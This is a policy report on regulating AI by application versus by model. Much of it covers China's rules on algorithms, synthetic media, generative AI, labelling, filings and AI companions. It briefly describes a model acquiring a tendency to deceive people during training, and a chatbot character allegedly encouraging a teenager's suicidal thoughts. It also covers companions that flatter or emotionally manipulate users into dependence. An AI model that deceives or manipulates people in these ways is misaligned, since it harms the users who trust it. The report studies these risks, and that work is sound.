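# Regulating AI by Application or by Model: How Each Approach Holds Up as One Model Does Many Jobs

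## Rules on uses, rules on models, and models that do many jobs

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties to an application, so a firm must follow them if it uses AI to recommend videos or sort job applicants, for example. Others attach duties to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products, or to the companies that develop those models. The European Union's AI Act does both. The distinction matters a great deal once one model does many jobs. It made little practical difference when most AI systems did one job each, because a rule about hiring software and a rule about the model inside it would have covered much the same thing.

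OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT does several very different jobs. In September 2025 a new feature, Pulse, began sending some paying customers five to ten cards a day of news and other updates, chosen to suit their earlier conversations (Bloomberg, *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing*, 2025). The assistant also edits photographs on request. *Screening resumes with ChatGPT*, a guide from the hiring-software company Workable, shows managers who have never used the assistant how to screen CVs with it. Some people treat it as a companion, and *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) lists "developing digital friendships" alongside emails and recipes among the everyday uses of such models.

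Each of these jobs once had its own software: a ranking algorithm inside a news or video app, a photo editor, an applicant-screening program, a companion app. Legislators wrote several laws with that kind of software in mind. China issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and in 2026 added rules for AI companions. New York City regulated automated hiring tools, and Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

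Single-purpose software suited such laws because its purpose was plain from its design. A developer chose a task and trained the system on past cases with known answers, such as whether loan applicants had repaid, to predict the answer in new cases. A January 2024 commentary from the think tank Brookings notes that nobody could use such a lending model to give medical advice or draft an email. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of general-purpose language models instead train them to fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, which gives the models an internal representation that is useful for tasks nobody trained them on. Users can then set the task through instructions. Brookings observes that an employer can turn such a model into a screening tool by telling it to rate job applications.

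The risk can change with the use, even when the model stays the same. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. If the restaurant also lets the model answer customers' questions about allergens, a mistake could kill someone.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law's trigger is the fact that brings a system, a model or a company within it. Laws and rules on physical tools use several kinds of trigger. Coglianese and Crum, who compare general-purpose models to Swiss army knives, note that many governments restrict switchblades because of their form, airports keep almost all knives out of the cabin, surgeons need a licence, and the law punishes people who injure others with a blade. AI laws use a similar range of triggers.

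- An *application rule* applies because of what someone uses a system for, or what service it provides. The EU AI Act, for example, forbids the use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- A *model rule* applies because of a property of the model itself, such as its generality or the amount of computation that went into training it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans from developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.
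- A *developer rule* applies because of a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on research towards broadly capable AI.
- A *conduct rule* forbids an act, whatever the tool. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster writes the emails or has a model write them.

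The trigger determines who has duties but doesn't determine what the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could use a model's training to identify a company and then regulate matters unrelated to that model, such as how the company vets its staff or protects its research secrets. Many statutes also contain more than one trigger, so it is safer to classify individual provisions than whole laws.

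There is disagreement about which trigger suits general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues think the model is usually a poor target. A children's story, a legal brief and computer code raise different worries, and when one model produces all three, they share only its technical properties, such as size. Rules on the model therefore end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and colleagues would reserve such rules for severe and plausible risks that stem from the technology itself, where rules on uses and consequences are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan, by contrast, consider a model that acquires a tendency to deceive people while its developer is training it. The businesses that later use it will have little ability to detect this, and may be among those deceived, so a duty placed on them does no good.

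Much of the disagreement between the two positions comes from their focus on different harms. A biased rejection letter depends heavily on the setting in which a model is used, whereas a deceptive tendency stays with the model in every setting. Both pairs of claims could be true at once.

### Two meanings of "regulate uses"

People who oppose model rules often say that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave its development alone. Some mean application rules, which set new duties for listed uses. Others mean relying on conduct rules, with the authorities enforcing existing law against harmful acts and imposing no duties specific to AI.

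In a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) posted on his blog, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wanted regulation of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), uses nearly the same language for a different view. He argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not regulate how manufacturers make hammers, and that laws on fraud, deceptive trade practices, antitrust and civil rights already apply to people who use AI to break them. In an interview, a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he complained that listeners hear "regulate use, do not regulate development" as "do not regulate".

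His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups that would bear the cost of rules on development, so it has an interest in the answer. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to set a national standard for model transparency as well as punish harmful uses. American lawmakers have become more willing to regulate development, as McDaniel (2026) reported in September in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

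The policy writer Dean Ball found a good example of the difference in May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o. A researcher turned on his phone's camera and asked the model to guess how he was feeling, which it did. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball cited the EU's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools and asked whether ChatGPT had just become unlawful there. The question would not arise under the conduct rules he preferred, because anyone may lawfully infer emotions from a face. The ban depends on setting and purpose, so an employer who used the feature on staff would have a legal problem that a user at home would not. OpenAI's position is harder to work out, because it sells the same product to both.

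Ball was answering the economist Samuel Hammond, who had argued that rules on uses tend to spread further than rules on the technology. Hammond replied that the example proved his point. He agreed that conduct rules would be better than the EU's approach, but thought they were irrelevant to whether to single out the leading laboratories for oversight.

Conduct rules have the advantage of already existing. Rohit Chopra, then head of the US consumer finance regulator, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him with approval. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* goes further, arguing that heavier penalties for AI will deter adoption and favour firms that can afford lawyers. But liability applies after the harm is done, and Coglianese and Crum add that an injured person may struggle to prove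 who caused it. California is now testing the reach of existing law in *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats as a test of whether laws written for humans can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents.

### Who can see a fault and who can fix it

Other firms usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person it affects. A *model developer* trains the model. A *product maker* adapts it and sells, for instance, a recruitment tool. A *deployer*, here an employer, uses the tool in its own work. The job applicant has no say in any of this. Sources use these terms differently: in the EU AI Act, a "provider" places a model or system on the market and a "deployer" uses it, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the product maker.

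Suppose the recruitment tool marks down people with gaps in their careers. The model may have learned to do this from its training text. The developer is then best placed to correct the model, though firms further down the supply chain may be able to work around the problem. The cause may instead be the product maker's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Several firms can each add a prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation sees only its own. The employer may also have asked for "continuous experience" without thinking about parents or people who have been ill. An applicant who sees only a rejection can't tell which of these caused it.

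Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is lost along this chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not what customers will do with them. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The business at the end understands its own use best but may never hear about failures that a developer found months earlier. Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy. In other cases, nobody knows about the risk because it appears only when components from different firms interact. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can see little of the chain, usually just past its contractual partners.

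Before release, developers may be unable to foresee how their models will be used. But Brookings notes that companies selling access to their models have logs of what customers do with them, and that nobody else has as broad a view of how the models are used. A developer that publishes its model for others to run on their own machines doesn't get these logs.

A firm's position in the chain also affects what it can test. The maker of a single-purpose screening system can set aside some past cases and check its predictions against what happened, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check. Wang and colleagues argue that scores on broad capability tests are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular job, especially after another firm has changed the prompt or fine-tuned the model (trained it further on that firm's own material). A duty to test for bias before sale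 is therefore much easier to meet for a dedicated product than for the model underneath it.

One flawed update to a widely used model can also affect many products, as *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI supply chains lack the modular parts and spare capacity that help other industries isolate and correct a failure.

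Lawmakers have some tools for dividing responsibility. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. American product liability law generally holds a component supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier substantially helped build it into the larger product. Wang and colleagues doubt that this rule works well for AI, because fine-tuning alters the component and a court cannot easily separate the original model from the customer's changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes making whoever controls each layer of a system liable for that layer. On this view, a contract that names the customer as the system's owner would not by itself make the customer liable for parts it cannot change.

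### Five tests for a trigger

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) collects six criteria for a good legal definition from EU and American law and legislative practice: a definition should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. General-purpose models make some of these criteria especially hard to meet, and they also raise the issues of how to divide duties along the supply chain and how to enforce the rules. Five questions cover these criteria and issues.

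1. *Does the trigger still catch the system when functions merge?* OpenAI is retiring Pulse, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* tells users that they can still get a personal daily briefing through scheduled tasks, a general feature for recurring jobs. A rule written for news-recommendation products might cover Pulse and leave the scheduled task in doubt. Companies can also redesign a product to escape a definition. Wang and colleagues recall that EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, and that seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield crops with similar traits.

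2. *Does it catch too much?* A definition can fail in both directions at once. A threshold based on computation, in an example from Wang and colleagues, could sweep in a harmless climate model and miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation.

3. *Do the duties fall on someone able to meet them?* Reed and colleagues cite the principle that a responsible party needs knowledge of a risk and control over it at the same time. HB 60, a New Mexico bill, would require disclosure of the owners or sources of datasets and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. The maker of a credit-scoring system could write that list. For a model trained on billions of pieces of text, it is hard to say what the factors would be.

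4. *How quickly can someone amend the rule?* Precision and flexibility pull against each other here. A number is exact and may be out of date in two years; a phrase like "significant generality", from the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, will last longer and give lawyers more to argue about. It helps if a regulator can revise the number without a new statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect triggers based on company spending to need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

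5. *Has anyone enforced it?* Even existing law needs investigators who can build a case, and Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and more resources. Fines, orders and judgments are evidence that an authority can find a breach and prove it. Where a law has been in force for years without producing any, it may be that companies comply, or that nobody has looked.

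## China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI

Between March 2022 and September 2025, China brought four national instruments on AI services into force. They cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video), generative AI, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency in charge of online content, issued all four with various ministries. All are application rules, because they apply to firms according to the kind of service they offer, whatever the size of the model behind it. ChatGPT appeared five days after the CAC had finished the deep synthesis provisions, so the series shows how one regulator responded when a general model arrived halfway through its rulemaking.

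### Recommendation algorithms

The recommendation provisions grew out of Chinese state media's 2017 criticism of Toutiao, a news app whose owner, ByteDance, let an algorithm pick each reader's stories. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this practice as a threat to the Communist Party's ability to choose which stories reach the public. He shows that other complaints also shaped the rules. In 2020 a magazine article about food-delivery riders, whose routes and deadlines came from algorithms, caused an outcry, and within a year the rules had gained clauses on riders' pay and rest. The government was also cracking down on large technology companies in 2021, which explains the clauses on unfair competition and price discrimination.

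The CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator signed the recommendation rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists five kinds of technique. The first is "generative or synthetic-type", followed by personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. As worded, the rules therefore covered generation nine months before ChatGPT's release. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, also includes generative algorithms in their scope.

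Most of the duties are nevertheless written for services that recommend content in a feed. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows. They may not build models that lead users into addiction or overspending. Users can refuse personalisation, delete the tags that record their interests, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Two provisions deal with synthetic content. Providers may not generate fake news, and they must label unmarked synthetic material before passing it on. For many breaches, a firm that refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

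Some of this makes little sense for a chatbot. A video app still works with recommendations switched off, but a chatbot can't work without the algorithm that generates its answers. As an alternative, the same article lets users opt out of targeting based on their personal characteristics. For a chatbot, that might mean switching off its memory of earlier conversations, though the provisions were clearly written with interest tags in mind.

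### Synthetic media

While officials worked on rules for recommendation algorithms, face-swap videos spreading online drew their attention to deepfakes. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term, which ended up in the title of the rules on deepfakes. On 25 November 2022, the CAC and the industry and public security ministries signed these rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023.

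The definition of deep synthesis in Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) covers much more than face-swaps. In the translation held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, it includes the use of generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information. Its list of examples starts with text and includes "question-and-answer dialogues", so it closely fits ChatGPT, even though it was written before ChatGPT's release.

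The duties on synthetic media are heavier than those on recommendation. Providers must verify users' real identities, check both inputs and outputs, keep logs, and issue corrections when someone uses the service to spread false information. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their consent. All output must carry a technical mark. Output that might mislead the public also needs a conspicuous label, and the first types listed are "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" that simulate a human being.

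These provisions also cover suppliers. A "technical supporter", meaning a firm that supplies the technology behind someone else's service, must keep its training data secure and review its algorithms regularly. According to the translation held by CYRILLA, it must also follow the filing procedure from the recommendation provisions. A company that supplies a model to a hundred apps therefore has duties of its own, which many application rules don't impose. App stores must check that the services they carry have made their filings.

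### Why ChatGPT led to another rule

When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the definition in China's deep synthesis provisions already covered it, but officials at the CAC judged the provisions insufficient. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives several reasons. The provisions were a response to deepfakes, and a label that warns viewers about a fake video does much less about the problems of generated text. Someone using a chatbot usually knows that a machine is answering, and the worry is that the answer may be false or, for the CAC, politically unacceptable. The technology was also becoming general-purpose. And the provisions covered only services provided through the internet, so a model running offline would not have been covered.

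The new rule therefore covered almost the same applications but addressed different concerns. The definition in the deep synthesis provisions still applied when functions merged, but regulators had designed the duties for another problem.

On 11 April 2023, about nineteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published a draft that would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and to generate only content that was "true and accurate". Sheehan doubted that anyone could comply, since the training text comes from millions of websites and the models sometimes make things up. Chinese scholars and companies debated the draft publicly, and many sought a way to keep content controls without stifling a young industry.

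The final measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and the text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is considerably softer than the draft. Providers must now take "effective measures" to increase the truth and accuracy of their data and the accuracy and reliability of their output. The draft had also required that output not discriminate by race or sex; the final text requires effective measures to prevent discrimination. Both changes replaced a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. Developers can comply with this, but inspectors will find a breach harder to prove. Other requirements survived, including "Core Socialist Values", respect for intellectual property and the filing.

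The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final version, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, which have more to do with growth and research than with policing speech. Their involvement probably helps explain the softening, although public criticism of the draft would also have contributed.

The generative AI rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Although offering a service triggers the rules, several of the duties concern how the provider builds and trains its model. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, write clear rules for the people who label training data, and spot-check their work. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it and correct the model, for instance by further training. Inspectors can ask about the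 sources of training data and how the algorithm works.

### Models that the public cannot use

The generative AI measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering a generative service to the mainland public. A hospital can experiment with a model, and a bank can give one to its staff, without taking on any of the duties just described. China's general laws on data, cybersecurity and personal information still apply to these organizations.

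This is a sensible place to draw the line for a regulator worried about public opinion, since a model that the public cannot use will not sway it. It works less well for other harms. The measures do not protect job applicants ranked by an employer's own model, because the employer does not offer that model to the public. If a laboratory trained a very capable model and kept it for internal use, the measures would also not require anyone to check whether it had picked up a tendency to deceive people, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

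The definition of a provider includes firms that offer generation through a programmable interface (API), so a developer that sells access instead of running an app still counts as a provider. But the measures do not define "the public", and a developer whose only customers are businesses could argue that it does not serve the public.

### Labels

The labelling measures of 2025 built on existing requirements rather than responding to a new product. The earlier instruments had all called for labels but gave little detail on how to make them, and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* describes the new rules as implementing those requirements. The CAC published the measures on 14 March 2025 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National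 Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures and a compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides a full translation of the standard.

Article 2 of AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) applies the measures to online service providers that come under the recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI rules. This cross-reference avoids a fourth definition that might go out of date, but it also carries over every doubt about the existing three.

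A provider must add a visible or audible label wherever the deep synthesis provisions require a conspicuous one. A chatbot can carry a notice in its interface, while a video needs one on its opening screen or near the player. The provider must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Social media platforms then check uploads. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is synthetic. If only the uploader says it is synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If the platform finds only traces of generation, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic. A user can obtain a copy without a visible label if the service agreement states the user's responsibilities and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months.

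The 2025 measures also clarified that labelling covers text, which they list first. The generative AI measures had mentioned only "images and video" in their labelling requirement for providers, even though the deep synthesis provisions listed smart dialogue.

### The algorithm registry

The recommendation provisions created a registry, which has been their most durable part. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. The provisions define neither phrase, so the CAC has wide discretion over who must file, and small firms have to guess whether they must.

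The 2022 text describes filing as a notification. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider reports its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. Sheehan adds that developers must say which datasets they trained the algorithm on. The authorities have thirty working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete. The provider displays that number in its app, and the public can see a shortened version of the filing.

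The same firms must carry out a security assessment. The recommendation provisions refer to other state regulations for its contents. The deep synthesis provisions add an assessment for tools that edit faces or voices, or that generate material touching on national security or the national image. Firms can do this assessment themselves or hire a professional body. The same provisions require another assessment when a firm launches a new function that could affect public opinion. The generative AI measures repeat the general duty to assess and require providers to file under the 2022 procedure.

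Companies had to list each algorithm separately in the registry. Sheehan reports that some had to make more than five filings for one app, with separate entries for functions such as personalised recommendation and content filtering. This suits an app built from separate parts, but a single general model can recommend, filter and write, and it is unclear how many algorithms it counts as.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now keeps separate lists for generative AI. A generative service files with the national office, while an application that only calls a filed model, for instance through an API, registers with the local office. The CAC's regular notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*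 (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations are growing faster than filings, with 224 added in September and October 2026 compared with 133 filings.

This arrangement deals with part of the supply-chain problem. An application must display its model's name and a filing or registration number, so an inspector who finds a fault in the product can trace the underlying model. The measures attach the filing duty to services, but the regulator has also started to describe it in terms of models. The targets of its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI included "large-model" filing and registration (大模型备案登记).

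The filings also show that the deep synthesis provisions' gap for offline services has mattered. In July 2026 Beijing's internet regulator announced filings for seven generative services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Sina, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). The definition in the generative AI measures does not require an internet service.

The burden of these requirements depends partly on how long filing takes. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). On 9 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) replaced the registry's old website with a single portal for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The portal gives firms one place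 to file, but the filings remain separate.

### One chatbot under four rules

Suppose a company trains its own model and offers a free chatbot to the public in mainland China. People can use it to make pictures, imitate a voice, and get a morning news briefing suited to their interests. The chatbot would surely count as able to influence public opinion, because it has a mass audience and delivers news.

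| What the company must do | Where the duty comes from | Duplicate or gap |
|---|---|---|
| File the algorithm and display its number | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI | Duplicate; the later texts rely on the 2022 procedure |
| File the generative service with the CAC | Generative AI | Single duty, on a separate list |
| Carry out a security assessment | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI | Duplicate, with extra triggers for voices and new functions |
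| Label synthetic content | All four | Duplicate; the 2025 measures supply the method |
| Stop illegal content and report it | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI | Duplicate |
| Run a complaints channel | Recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI | Duplicate |
| Protect children from addiction | Recommendation, generative AI | Duplicate |
| Verify users' real identities | Deep synthesis | Single duty |
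| Let users refuse personalisation | Recommendation | Single duty, awkward for a chatbot |
| Hold a permit to provide news | Recommendation | Single duty, relevant to the briefing |
| Use training data from lawful sources and improve its quality | Generative AI | Single duty; deep synthesis adds data security |
| Tell job applicants that an employer used the chatbot to rank them | None | Gap |
| Assess the model while it is still for internal use only | None | Gap |

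If the company built its chatbot on a model that another firm had already filed, it would register with the local office instead of making the national generative AI filing. The model's supplier might then have to make a deep synthesis filing as a technical supporter.

The duplicate requirements are less burdensome than they look in the table, because one complaints channel or one set of labels can satisfy several rules. They matter more when a firm fails to comply, because the penalty for much the same omission may depend on which rules an official applies. A firm that lets unlabelled synthetic content through can be fined under the recommendation provisions. The generative AI measures set no fine of their own. They refer to other laws, and fall back on warnings and suspension of the service.

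These rules leave a gap for job applicants because they mainly protect users and the public sphere. Under the recommendation provisions, the duty to explain a decision covers effects on users, and here the user is the employer. An applicant who never uses the chatbot can rely on little beyond general law and the provider's duty to guard against discrimination when training its model.

### What the authorities have enforced

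The CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026. Its first targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over six million pieces of content and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The number of products is more than six times the combined total of services and applications on the two generative AI lists in October. The comparison is rough because one filed model can support many products, but it suggests that many products either had no filing or broke some other rule.

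The announcement does not include the number of products in each group, so it is hard to judge how well the filing duty works. The evidence of enforcement through app stores is better. Huawei's store now checks for generative AI filings and labels before it accepts an app. Losing access to the store is probably a bigger threat to a small developer than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

The campaign's second phase mostly targeted content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts penalised and action against some 2,400 sites and apps. Officials published examples in seven categories. Six concerned accounts, such as those that had posted invented disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities or disturbing cartoons for children. The seventh concerned AI products, where agents had produced sexual material and other content harmful to minors. The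 authorities could do much of this under a conduct rule against publishing such content. The figures show active enforcement, but they are better evidence of the authorities' reach over what people post than of how the specific duties on algorithms and training data work.

### Targeted rules, one after another

Sheehan calls this way of making rules "vertical and iterative". It is vertical because each rule covers a group of related applications, whereas a horizontal law such as the EU AI Act tries to cover all applications. A group can be large, as with the recommendation provisions, which cover everything from social media feeds to estimated waiting times for meals. The process is iterative because the CAC issues another rule when it finds the last one inadequate.

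One claimed advantage of targeted rules is speed. China's generative AI rule came into force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, even with a full public consultation. The recommendation provisions, the first of the rules, came more than four years after the campaign against Toutiao. Sheehan attributes the difference to reuse of the registry, which served as "regulatory scaffolding" and let later drafters add a filing requirement in a sentence. Another possible explanation, unrelated to targeting, is that ministries issued these rules without taking them through the national legislature. A narrow bill that had to pass a parliament could easily take longer than a broad decree.

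The other advantage is expertise. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors to explain them. Sheehan sees those meetings as a way for officials to learn what they did not know and whom to hire. The CAC now completes more than sixty generative AI filings a month, which is good evidence of administrative capacity but weaker evidence that officials understand the models better.

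However, companies have to work out which of several overlapping definitions applies to them, and Sheehan concedes that this causes confusion. Chinese regulators accept that confusion as a consequence of keeping up with the technology. The overlap has also had a benefit, because the 2022 and 2023 definitions were broad enough that chatbots were never outside the law for long. A stronger objection is that China still had to write a new rule for each new function, despite its broad definitions. In 2026 it added rules for AI companions, although a companion app already counted as a generative AI service, a deep synthesis service and, on the wording of Article 2, a recommendation service.

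## China's 2026 rules on AI companions and agents

A companion app is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or relative and usually remembers its user from day to day. Most duties in China's earlier rules concern content, but a companion can make its user dependent on it without generating anything illegal. The 2023 generative AI measures mentioned addiction without specifying what providers should do about it.

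*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the background to a new rule. China had spent years limiting children's use of video games, so officials already had tools such as time limits and a "minor mode" for phones. Chinese policy discussions also often cited an American lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a Character.ai character had subtly encouraged her teenage son's suicidal thoughts.

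### From human-like AI to continuous emotional interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The draft covered any AI service for the mainland public that simulates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts with people emotionally. Singer and Sheehan noted that nearly every public chatbot could meet this definition, since chatbots talk like people and most will discuss feelings if asked, but they doubted that the CAC would apply it so broadly. The draft required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations, and almost all Chinese AI companies train on such data.

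Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards, proposed a test to narrow the scope. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". Because the test is based on how a system behaves, whatever the product is called, a general assistant could come under the rule for one conversation and not for the next. That suits a product with many functions, but the provider would have to keep checking conversations for emotional content to know when its duties began.

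The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that provide "sustained emotional interaction" (translation from Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, and education and research tools, unless these involve such interaction.

The proviso weakens these exclusions. An AI mathematics tutor is excluded, but the measures might apply if it also comforts a lonely pupil every evening. The measures do not set a number of days or messages after which interaction counts as continuous. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the central concept still needs a clearer boundary, and suggest combining a general definition with a list of examples.

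The final text also changed several duties.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent only where the data are sensitive personal information |
| A user who raises self-harm | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene, for example by offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
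| Children | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; parental consent for other companion services if the child is under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and clear warnings, with no such ban |

AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* concludes that the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, while strengthening child protection. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had also warned that a human takeover could worsen a person's distress, because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation that had seemed private.

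### What companion services must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China's final measures forbid providers from flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing users' social lives a goal of the service. These prohibitions concern how a companion treats its user over weeks or months, so a filter that checks one message at a time would probably miss violations.

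The rules also require providers to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and to remind them about their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat, in a pop-up or something equally visible, that the content comes from AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Users can copy or delete their chat histories.

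Providers must also identify which users are children, while protecting their privacy, and switch them to a minor mode. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an outline of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. A user wrongly treated as a child can appeal.

Most of these duties fall on a firm that can meet them. The company running a companion app sees the conversations and controls the reminders, while the underlying model's developer may do neither. The measures also regulate training data, but those duties apply to providers that train or fine-tune models themselves. Dong and Wang want the law to distinguish direct from indirect providers, since many companion apps run on another firm's model.

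A provider must assess safety when it launches a companion service or adds companion functions, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator. The measures do not specify whether the provider of a general assistant should count everyone who uses the app or only those who use it for company. Providers must also file their algorithms in the registry that the 2022 recommendation rules created, and app stores must check the filings and assessments.

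The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if a breach has harmed someone's life or health. Either amount is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, which owns the assistant Doubao. The authorities can also stop a provider from registering new users or order it to close the service, and a large company has much more reason to fear these penalties.

### Doubao and Qwen withdraw their custom agents

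Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general assistants like ChatGPT. Both had let people use or create "agents", versions of the chatbot with a name, a personality and a way of speaking. Chen reports that these included assistants and tutors as well as companions and role-playing characters. On the night of 3 July, Doubao notified users that its agent feature would close on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. The next morning, Qwen notified users that it would disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-made agents on 10 July, and its remaining agent functions on 15 July.

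Neither company cited the measures as its reason. Doubao referred to "product function adjustments", and Qwen attributed the 10 July closures to upgrades and maintenance, according to National Business Daily's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). But the measures probably played a part, given the dates and Qwen's reference to humanlike interaction.

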